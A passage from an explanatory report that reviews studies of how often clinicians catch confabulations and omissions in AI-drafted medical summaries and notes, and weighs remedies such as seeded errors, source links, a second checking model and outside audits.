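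Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two attendings judged each pair, for 200 comparisons in total. They found the physicians' version freer of confabulations in 26% of comparisons and the AI version in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. When the versions differed, the difference was usually slight. Attendings attributed many of the AI's confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, which the tool often produced because it had to work from summaries of summaries. They also rated the AI versions more complete, and the two versions about equal overall.

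Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors, but the study did not count confabulations before editing. If the AI drafts started with twice as many as the physicians' drafts, residents could have caught the same share in each and still left twice as many in the AI text. The study therefore shows that the AI text was still less accurate than the physicians' after three minutes of editing, but it does not show that residents checked it less carefully. Trust in AI is also an unlikely explanation, unless residents recognized the tool's style.

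The Stanford pilot followed 11 hospital physicians in their normal work over ten weeks in 2025. They received nightly drafts and discharged 384 patients, using AI text in 219 of the discharge summaries (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 of the 100 had no potential for harm.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes an AI-written draft that was initially rated as likely to cause moderate harm. According to the draft, a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later concluded that the draft posed no risk.

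The pilot relied on physicians' reports, so it counted only errors that they noticed. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study as describing the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", but the researchers learned of omissions only through that review. In the study by Lin and colleagues, clinicians who had software to help them search confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the same model. The Stanford physicians reported omissions in only a quarter of drafts. They may have mentioned only omissions they considered important, and the two projects produced their summaries differently, but the gap is large enough that the physicians may also have missed many.

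The feedback was also selective. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used at discharge but only 7% of those they did not use. If they rejected some drafts because of errors, most of those errors would be missing from the figures.

### One fabricated splint

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tracked a known error through review. They tested a tool built on Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited the tool's drafts for the same cases in a different order.

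The researchers found one confabulation and six omissions in the 50 drafts. The confabulation recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. All six had written up the same patient earlier, which made the error easier to catch. The result is also weak evidence of how often physicians catch other errors. Even if the six decisions about this one error counted as independent tests, catching five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

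The study does not show how often physicians restored the omitted facts. Song and colleagues checked the notes that the physicians had written without AI and found those facts missing from 21 of 36. They took this as a sign that the omissions were not critical to safety. The finding also suggests that physicians might not restore such facts to an AI draft, since they often leave them out of their own notes.

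Three other emergency physicians rated the drafts and notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

| | Written without AI | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly lowered their scores for correctness and completeness. The raters saw each AI draft six times, and neither decline was significant when the researchers used only the first ratings. Raters also agreed poorly about correctness. Still, the result casts some doubt on the residual-error formula's assumption that reviewers add no errors. A nearly correct draft contains few mistakes to fix and a lot of correct text that a hasty edit could damage. The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note, less than half the time they took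 without AI.

### Errors that physicians missed

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians caught errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

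PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four erroneous AI drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

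Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Their study could not test this, because every participant saw the same 18 drafts. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts and most were still missed, so errors don't have to be rare to escape notice. The physicians could suspect ketoacidosis without searching years of records, because the child had textbook signs of it. A chart summary that leaves out a diagnosis could be harder to correct.

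Some of these misses may have had little to do with AI. A physician who didn't know about new vaccination guidance could have written the same outdated advice without a draft. Because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, the study cannot show how many of the errors they would have made on their own. The physicians may also have taken less care than usual because no real patient would read the replies.

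Physicians caught a somewhat higher share of errors in a study of an older technology, speech recognition. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording so they could count the errors at every stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

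| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician | 7.8% | 21 |

In *For the record*, a review of voice technology in medicine and dentistry, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) credit human review with the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcriptionists removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and physicians then removed about 49% of those that remained. Physicians removed only 29% of all remaining errors, so they either noticed the important ones more often or left trivial ones alone. These are net figures, because a reviewer could also have added errors.

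The physicians had dictated these notes themselves, which should have helped them notice when the text did not match what they meant, but they still missed some dangerous omissions. One physician prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "as needed". The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. A doctor reviewing a summary of other people's notes would be even less likely to notice such an omission.

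### Physicians given flawed diagnoses

Wrong AI text can also mislead physicians who have been taught about its weaknesses. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received unaltered advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

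Physicians given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other cases. Physicians given unaltered advice also had the correct leading diagnosis in more cases (90.5%, compared with 76.1%).

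Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial instead shows the effect of wrong information. The design supports their objection, because every physician had access to AI advice. The trial therefore cannot show how well they would have done without it, or whether the same errors from a colleague would have misled them as much. The experiment that Sánchez cites, which compared advice from AI and human experts, suggests that a colleague's errors might have. A physician might also study the advice carefully, find it convincing and reach the wrong diagnosis without substituting it for her own reasoning.

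The two explanations call for different remedies. Warning doctors not to trust AI would do little if they accept any plausible error, even in a colleague's note. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, tested a way to make physicians scrutinize AI advice more.

The trial also differs from reviewing a chart summary. The physicians already had the facts of each case and had to judge whether a diagnosis fitted them, whereas a doctor checking a summary often has to find the facts first.

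### Why edit rates do not measure scrutiny

Hospitals can easily count how much of a draft clinicians change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that researchers commonly measure edit distance, the number of changes between the draft and the final text. Edit distance doesn't show whether a clinician checked the draft, because she might leave it unedited after comparing every line with the chart and finding it correct, or without reading it at all.

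Error and edit rates from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, reveal little about how well physicians reviewed AI-written notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians who created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. In separate data from the supplier on 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

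Taylor and colleagues did not link the ratings to the edits, so nobody can tell from these figures whether physicians corrected the dangerous errors. Physicians reported no problems in 68% of the rated drafts, and the unedited notes might all have come from drafts like these. But if physicians were just as likely to leave a flawed draft unedited as a sound one, about 0.8% of notes, or about 60 over the whole pilot, would have had a potentially serious error and no edits.

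Heavy editing doesn't reliably show that drafts contained errors either. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words but reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated. Family doctors changed only 8%, although some of their drafts had serious problems. There were only three ear, nose and throat specialists, and the edits and ratings may come from different notes. Still, a doctor can rewrite a third of a note because she prefers different wording or wants more detail.

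Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, examined the edits to 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted them into 713 passages. Forty per cent of these passages involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medicines. Changes to style and terminology were much less common, so these clinicians evidently read at least parts of their drafts for content.

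Even edits to clinical content do not always correct errors. One clinician corrected a garbled dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg, but other edits made "epilepsy" more specific, added that a patient lived with a spouse or changed "due to" to "likely due to". Counting edits does not separate corrections from other changes. The study also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so it provides no evidence about the drafts they accepted unchanged.

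The most important corrections can be very small. Changing "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" alters one word, or 0.25% of a 400-word note. If care is measured by how much text changes, a doctor who makes only that correction would look less careful than one who rewrites an introduction and leaves the dangerous instruction in place.

The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues made mistakes of this kind. For each erroneous draft, between 35% and 45% of them sent it without any edits, but at least 65% missed the error. At least a fifth therefore edited the message but still sent the error to the patient. A hospital that counted every edited message as properly reviewed would have included these.

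Physicians also keep much of the AI's wording when they edit. In the Seoul study, five of the six physicians produced edited notes that were closer to the AI draft than to the note they had written earlier for the same patient. The raters preferred the drafts on most measures, so keeping their wording may have been sensible. But when the final text stays close to the draft, a reader cannot tell whether the physician agreed with each statement or did not question it.

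Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the share of notes that physicians leave unedited and the share they edit heavily, since a change in either could be an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. If the unedited share rose from 15% to 30% after a software update, the hospital would need to audit both drafts and signed notes to learn whether the drafts had improved or physicians were checking them less carefully.

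### Checking over months and across models

Clinicians are likely to become complacent as they gain experience with a reliable tool, so measuring how carefully they check only once cannot show this change. None of the studies described here tracks the same clinicians' checking over many months or before and after a change of AI model.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study that recorded reading time in live use. Tai-Seale and colleagues analysed 10,679 replies by physicians with and without access to GPT-4 drafts. Physicians with access spent significantly longer reading and about the same time replying. This is some evidence that AI drafts don't immediately make people careless. But the drafts also gave physicians more text to read, and the study didn't test whether physicians read more accurate drafts less carefully.

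The Davis pilot lasted only two months. The notes in the Irvine study span more than ten months, but Guo and colleagues analysed them together and did not look for a trend. Stanford's tool stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot, until the hospital switched it off in April 2026 to prepare for a similar one from its record supplier. A hospital making such a switch can compare how many source notes the same physicians open before and after it, provided that auditors also measure the accuracy of both tools.

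Records of review time can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues reported a median "physician review time" of more than 23 hours for dictated notes. They counted from when the note was returned to the physician until she signed it, so the figure mostly measured how long the note waited. A log of how long a summary stays open on a screen can also overstate review time, because the doctor may be on the telephone.

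Clinicians' own estimates may be no more reliable. Nearly a third of the Stanford physicians' estimates of time saved exceeded 15 minutes per summary, but record logs showed savings of about three minutes at most. Physicians who misjudge their time by this much may also misjudge how thoroughly they check. The 70% checking rate in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* comes from 56 regular users at a Romanian hospital who estimated the share of AI texts they verified "line by line". A user could count a text as verified after reading every line without opening the chart.

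### An experiment that varies the error rate

To test the complacency argument directly, researchers would give clinicians chart summaries with different error rates and measure what share of the errors they catch. None of the studies described here did this. Biro and colleagues used a single error rate. Qazi and colleagues put deliberate errors in one group's advice and none in the other's, so they could not compare catch rates between the groups.

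Experiments also tend to include far more errors than a good tool would make. Half of the cases in Qazi's treatment group had wrong advice, and 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's mammogram study were wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice. Frequent errors let researchers collect enough data from a few dozen people, but the argument about complacency concerns what happens when errors are rare.

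A suitable experiment could randomly assign clinicians to review sets of summaries in which either 20% or 2% contain errors. Both groups would need to see some of the same errors, so that their catch rates could be compared on errors of equal difficulty. The shared errors should include omissions as well as false statements, and participants should have access to the full chart. They would also need enough practice to learn how reliable their tool was, without constant reminders that someone was testing their vigilance.

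Such an experiment would take a lot of clinicians' time. Suppose clinicians catch 60% of errors when errors are frequent and 45% when they are rare. Researchers would need about 170 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 850 summaries at a 20% error rate, but 8,500 at a 2% rate. At three minutes per review, the 8,500 summaries would take 425 hours, or eight and a half hours from each of 50 clinicians. The experiment would actually need more reviews than this, because one clinician's misses are not independent of each other.

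At these catch rates, clinicians would leave errors in 8% of the worse tool's summaries (20% × 0.40) and 1.1% of the better tool's (2% × 0.55). The experiment would support the claim about attention, but it would also show a large gain in accuracy.

### What the known catch rates imply

The existing catch rates help show when weaker review could cancel the benefit of better drafts. The table shows how much draft errors would have to fall to guarantee no more errors in the final records than before, even if nobody checked the new drafts.

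| Reviewers and text | Errors missed | Reduction in errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, drafted replies | 67% | 1.5 times fewer |
| Physicians, dictated notes already edited by a transcriptionist | 51% | 2 times fewer |
| Emergency physicians, the fabricated splint | 17% | 6 times fewer |
| Transcriptionists and physicians together, dictated notes | 4% | 22 times fewer |

These thresholds assume that the number of drafts and the average harm per error stay the same. The splint figure is based on a single error, so it is only an illustration.

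Physicians who miss two thirds of errors, as those in the study by Biro and colleagues did, can't get much worse at catching them. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, so at that miss rate about 15% of all replies would go out with an error. If a new model made errors in only 10% of drafts, patients would receive fewer erroneous messages even if physicians sent every draft unread. Even a smaller improvement, such as the 1.3-fold one between the two models that summarized emergency notes, would be offset only if physicians' catch rate fell from 33% to about 11%.

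Where review works well, stopping it would do much more damage to the accuracy of the record. The transcriptionists and physicians together removed about 96% of the clinically significant errors in the 217 dictated notes, leaving 21. If the software made a tenth as many such errors, the notes would contain 47 before review. A hospital that adopted this better software but stopped checking would therefore have a less accurate record, with more than twice as many clinically significant errors as before.

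Removing a layer of review can also leave more errors in signed notes, even if physicians remain equally vigilant. Suppose the hospital used this tenfold improvement to justify no longer using transcriptionists, and physicians still caught 49% of the errors they received. About 24 errors would remain in the signed notes, slightly more than before.

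## Ways to keep errors from slipping through review

Telling clinicians to be careful is the easiest remedy for weak review, but it has worked poorly. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and a 20-hour course on AI did not stop flawed advice from misleading the physicians in Qazi's first trial. Most other remedies change the task or the tool, or measure errors from outside the review. They address different premises of the complacency argument, so one that keeps reviewers alert may do nothing about errors that even an alert reviewer cannot see.

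### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is an error that someone deliberately adds to a draft to measure or sustain reviewers' attention. Seeding assumes that reviewers scrutinize drafts less when errors are rare. It lets them find errors often enough to keep looking, even when the tool itself rarely makes them.

Airports already test their screeners with fake threats. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require a system that inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a bag and tells screeners at once when a threat they have found is fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to retrain.

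Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators trust a system less. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Similarly, a doctor who distrusted her summaries might read the whole chart and then the summary. Bainbridge's warning applies mainly to planted errors that look like the tool's own. An airport screener tested with a fake gun soon learns that it was fake, so she has no reason to trust the X-ray machine less. A hospital would have to tell doctors just as promptly which errors it had planted.

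Mark Becker and colleagues at Michigan State University tested whether seeding helps people find rare targets. In their experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Each student searched 250 displays without feedback in one block. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays that showed the right answer after each response. Some students saw these scattered through the block, always with a T, while others saw them together in the middle, with a T in half of them. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

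However, the benefit was narrow. When participants looked for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. Eye tracking showed that the added displays drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items but did not make people inspect more of each display. In an earlier luggage experiment, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planted dose errors might therefore help doctors find wrong doses but not missing allergies.

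*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), which describes the luggage experiment, tested whether seeding could replace a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree. Chen and Howe compared a laboratory version of this arrangement with one in which a single observer searched each image and the time saved was spent on extra images that all contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. Observers knew about them, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

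When people searched for simulated tumours, seeding led them to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, and they became no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Seeding may also have taken more time. In their first experiment, which used letters, observers took 22.8 seconds with seeding to decide that an image had no target, and 13.5 seconds with double screening.

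The participants were not radiologists, and two readers are a demanding standard. Chart summaries rarely get a second reader, so a single reader without seeding is the more relevant comparison, and Becker's results on that comparison are encouraging. Chen and Howe also cite studies in which short bursts of frequent targets made airport screeners and cervical smear specialists more accurate, but the effect fades within a few dozen images.

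Seeding takes more of doctors' time per additional real error caught as the tool makes fewer errors. Suppose 1% of summaries contain an error, and doctors catch 45% of these errors but would catch 60% if errors seemed common. Raising the share of flawed summaries to 10% takes 100 seeded summaries for every 1,000 real ones. At three minutes each, doctors would spend 300 minutes on seeded summaries to catch 1.5 more real errors, or 200 minutes per additional error. If only 0.1% of summaries contained an error, the same rise in the catch rate would take about 2,200 minutes per additional error.

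Planting errors in live patient records would also be dangerous. Doctors who caught 60% of errors would miss 40 of the 100 planted ones, ten times the number of real errors they missed. Software could restore the correct text when the doctor signs, but many chart summaries have no signing step, and a doctor may renew a drug within a minute of reading the summary. Another clinician or AI tool could copy the planted error before the software removed it. To plant an omission, the hospital would have to hide a real fact, such as an allergy, from the person treating the patient.

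A hospital could avoid these risks by using practice summaries of fictitious patients. Evans and colleagues did something similar with mammograms, and no radiologist recognized a test case. A doctor might notice an unfamiliar patient on her list, though, and check that summary more carefully than the real ones.

### Links from statements to their sources

In NYU Langone's pilot, edited AI summaries still contained more false statements than physicians' summaries. The hospital then added a link from every fact in a summary to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Because the links let doctors check statements faster, they can spend less time on review and still catch as many errors. If links cut a three-minute check to one minute, the time needed to find an error at a 0.5% error rate would fall from 1,000 minutes to about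 333.

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) had 46 clinicians and medical students try a tool that let them click a sentence in an AI summary to open the source note with the matching line highlighted. Participants gave the tool an average score of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They said they wanted to check selected statements, such as important or surprising ones, rather than every sentence. The study used invented charts and did not measure whether the links helped anyone find an error.

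*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether clinicians look beyond a summary. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with a list of sources at the end. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions.

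The physicians used only the summary for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures but for 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. They were no less accurate when they used the summary, answering 88.0% of questions correctly with it and 86.4% with only the record. They valued the references, but some wanted to see a source by hovering over it instead of scrolling to the end. The study did not report how often they opened a source or noticed an error in a summary, so it cannot show whether references help physicians catch more errors.

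Links can also point to the wrong evidence. The tool that Parambath and colleagues tested linked each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note, and labelled the match verified if the similarity score was at least 0.70. "Continue tacrolimus" and "Stop tacrolimus" differ by one word, so the tool could label a dangerous error verified. A doctor who trusted the label and didn't click the link would miss the contradiction.

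Even an accurate link to the source can leave the doctor with much of the checking. Duke University's Scout attaches a citation to every claim, and an earlier manual review of 187 claims found no fabrications. But in April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that Scout sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. A doctor who followed the citation would have had to redo the sum to catch the error. Yeh and colleagues report that the results looked plausible, and that only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake.

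Duke's team told Scout to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users. This removed a source of error and made checking easier, since a doctor only has to compare two pieces of text. The team found the mistake before any affected summary reached a patient's chart.

### Judging first and seeing the AI second

A doctor who forms a view before reading the AI summary may notice an error because it conflicts with that view, even if she is not looking for errors. This remedy is aimed mainly at automation bias, but it also weakens the premise that less scrutiny means fewer errors are caught.

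*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers in plain language. Wrong answers with explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own judgement deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation.

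The order in which the clinician and the AI answer also affects the AI. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which a language model answered either before or after a clinician. Its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. A model that has seen the clinician's answer may therefore provide little independent check on it. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first or at the same time as the AI.

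Hospitals may lose some of the AI's benefit this way. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them early, but did little once physicians had formed a hypothesis. Both findings could arise because people who have made up their minds are harder to sway, whether the advice is right or wrong. People may also search less thoroughly at first if they know help will follow, as an eye-tracking study of CAD found.

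Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output is harder with summaries than with diagnoses, because the doctor would have to read the patient's chart, which would take the time the summary is meant to save. A quicker option would be for a doctor who knows the patient to recall recent decisions and drug changes before opening the summary. A doctor meeting the patient for the first time could start with one reliable source, such as the current prescriptions. Either method would help catch only errors involving the facts the doctor had recalled or looked up.

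### Explanations and confidence signals

An AI can also explain its answer or show how confident it is. Either could help a doctor decide what to check and catch more errors with the same effort. Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

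| What radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often with this reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify errors. Part of the improvement probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. One analysis that adjusted for these differences still favoured step-by-step reasoning.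 Another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit, but it left out cases in which the AI made the most difference.

The list of five diagnoses may have misled radiologists by looking complete. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which people became less likely to think of missing possibilities as a list grew longer. A chart summary with a tidy section for every diagnosis could likewise make a doctor less likely to wonder what it leaves out. Explanations are also less useful for summaries than for diagnoses. A doctor can judge an argument for a diagnosis against her medical knowledge, but she can't learn from an argument whether a colleague stopped a drug last week.

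The later trial by Qazi and colleagues tested behavioural nudges on 72 physicians. A nudge is a prompt or design change that steers people's choices without removing any option. There is some evidence against the idea, since Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students to question their first impressions did not reduce diagnostic errors. With chart summaries, a nudge would have to lead doctors to open the record, because rereading the summary would reveal few omissions. Once errors become rare, false alarms from confidence signals also outnumber real errors.

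### Targeted review and a second model as checker

Hospitals can also have doctors give more attention to some summaries than to others. Amoei and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on cases with warning signs, such as citations that do not support a claim, answers that change when the model runs again, or a patient who is very ill or has an unusual condition. For summaries, a long chart would be another sign. Doctors can check fewer summaries and still catch as many errors if these signs predict errors well. A hospital would still need to review some of the remaining summaries at random, because errors will get through in them if the signs predict poorly.

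A second AI model could check every draft, however long the chart. Fewer errors would then depend on the clinician's attention, so a falling catch rate would be less able to cancel the gain from better drafts. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a way to check the facts in AI-written clinical text against the patient's record.

OmitEHR, the Stanford software that looks for omissions, learned what belongs in a summary from 5,000 hospital stays that clinicians had summarized. For each new patient, it picks the 100 sentences in the notes that a clinician would most likely include. A language model then compares these sentences with the AI summary, and the software lists any that the summary leaves out. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

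Two clinicians reviewed 250 of these suggestions. Of those, 56% were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, but only 28% according to both. Even the lower figure is better than many drug alerts achieve. But the clinicians saw an AI-written note on the context of each suggestion, which may have swayed them. They also saw no decoys, so Lin and colleagues could not tell how often the clinicians would have approved a bad suggestion.

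Nobody measured what share of all omissions the software found. In tests against clinicians' summaries, its top 100 sentences included on average only 52% of the sentences those summaries reflected. The software also learned from clinicians' choices, so it may overlook whatever clinicians habitually leave out. In the Seoul study, the physicians had also left out most of the facts missing from the AI drafts.

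A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose drafts contain 100 errors, the software catches 80% and clinicians working alone would catch 60%. If the two miss errors independently, clinicians catch 12 of the 20 errors that the software leaves, and 8 remain. But if the software catches every error that clinicians would have caught, clinicians catch none of the 20 it leaves. Their catch rate then drops from 60% to zero, even though they are just as careful as before.

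In a 1986 experiment that Amoei and colleagues describe, teams independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and tests showed that the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, mammograms that are difficult for radiologists tend to be difficult for AI. Two language models reading the same ambiguous note could easily make the same mistake.

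A clinician and a model may share fewer errors than two models do. A study of 2,133 written cases found that physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This is a reason to keep a clinician in the process even when a second model is more accurate.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt an AI tool, they have clinicians working without AI and the model judge the same cases, then count how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in just 0.71% of cases. The model is therefore a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests, because it errs in only 7.5% of all cases but misses 16% of the clinicians' errors.

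Few hospitals could run such an audit reliably. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a tool whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

Doctors may also check a draft less carefully if they know that software has already checked it. In the example with 100 errors, the software misses 20 and doctors alone would miss 40, so the record would still have fewer errors if doctors stopped checking altogether. But if the software caught only half of the errors and doctors stopped checking, 50 would remain. Software that is less thorough than doctors can therefore make the record worse if they come to rely on it.

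### Monitoring from outside the review

Clinicians cannot report errors they do not notice, so a hospital needs another way to find out how many get through. Such monitoring can show whether weaker review has cancelled the gain from better drafts, though it does not make anyone more attentive.

UCSF is developing a platform called IMPACC (Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care). Yazdany says it is designed to track automation bias and loss of skill, among other things. Her team studies whether physicians edit AI-written notes differently over time and collects safety reports that physicians submit in the software. It is also building language models to pick out the most serious reports. Edits and reports don't capture errors that nobody noticed. At the same workshop, Lee warned that monitoring after launch often amounts to "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

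Auditors can find unnoticed errors by comparing a random sample of signed summaries with the charts, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If 1% of summaries contain an error, auditors have to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% after a software update, they would need about 2,300 summaries from before the update and as many from after it. At ten minutes per summary, that would take more than 750 hours. Common errors need much smaller samples. About 390 summaries from each period would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share with an omission.

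Auditors also have to compare drafts with signed versions to learn whether review is getting weaker. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 drafts with errors. If doctors corrected 12 of those, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. So a hospital could establish that its record is fairly accurate long before it could tell whether its doctors had become complacent.

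Duke increases its checks as more people use a saved prompt. A prompt shared by up to about five people must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed in more than 85% of them, and one shared by up to about 20 people needs at least 30 evaluated runs. Prompts approved for the whole health system also get continuing automated fact-checks. By August 2026, users had run 752 saved prompts, and two of them had completed the system-wide approval.

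Passing the early thresholds is weak evidence of safety. A prompt that succeeds in five out of five cases could still fail almost half the time, and one that succeeds in 30 out of 30 could fail about 10% of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that no one has independently validated the thresholds. But Duke also logs every response, so when it finds a defect, it can identify the users who may have seen it. This gives the hospital a chance to correct errors the original reader missed.

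### Whether clinicians should review every summary

Supporters of reviewing every summary argue that someone must be responsible for what is in the record, and that the treating clinician is best able to judge whether it fits the patient. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) holds that AI supports decisions while humans remain responsible for them.

In a separate policy paper, AMIA describes human oversight as integral to the use of AI in health care. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of doctors said that physicians should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI. The survey did not measure how many errors doctors catch.

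The stronger argument is based on the clinician's knowledge of the patient. Yazdany could catch the tacrolimus error from memory, but a checker with access only to older notes would probably have approved it. A doctor may also know that a patient never fills a prescription that the chart lists as current. But this argument applies only to clinicians who know the patient, and many people read a chart summary because they don't know the patient.

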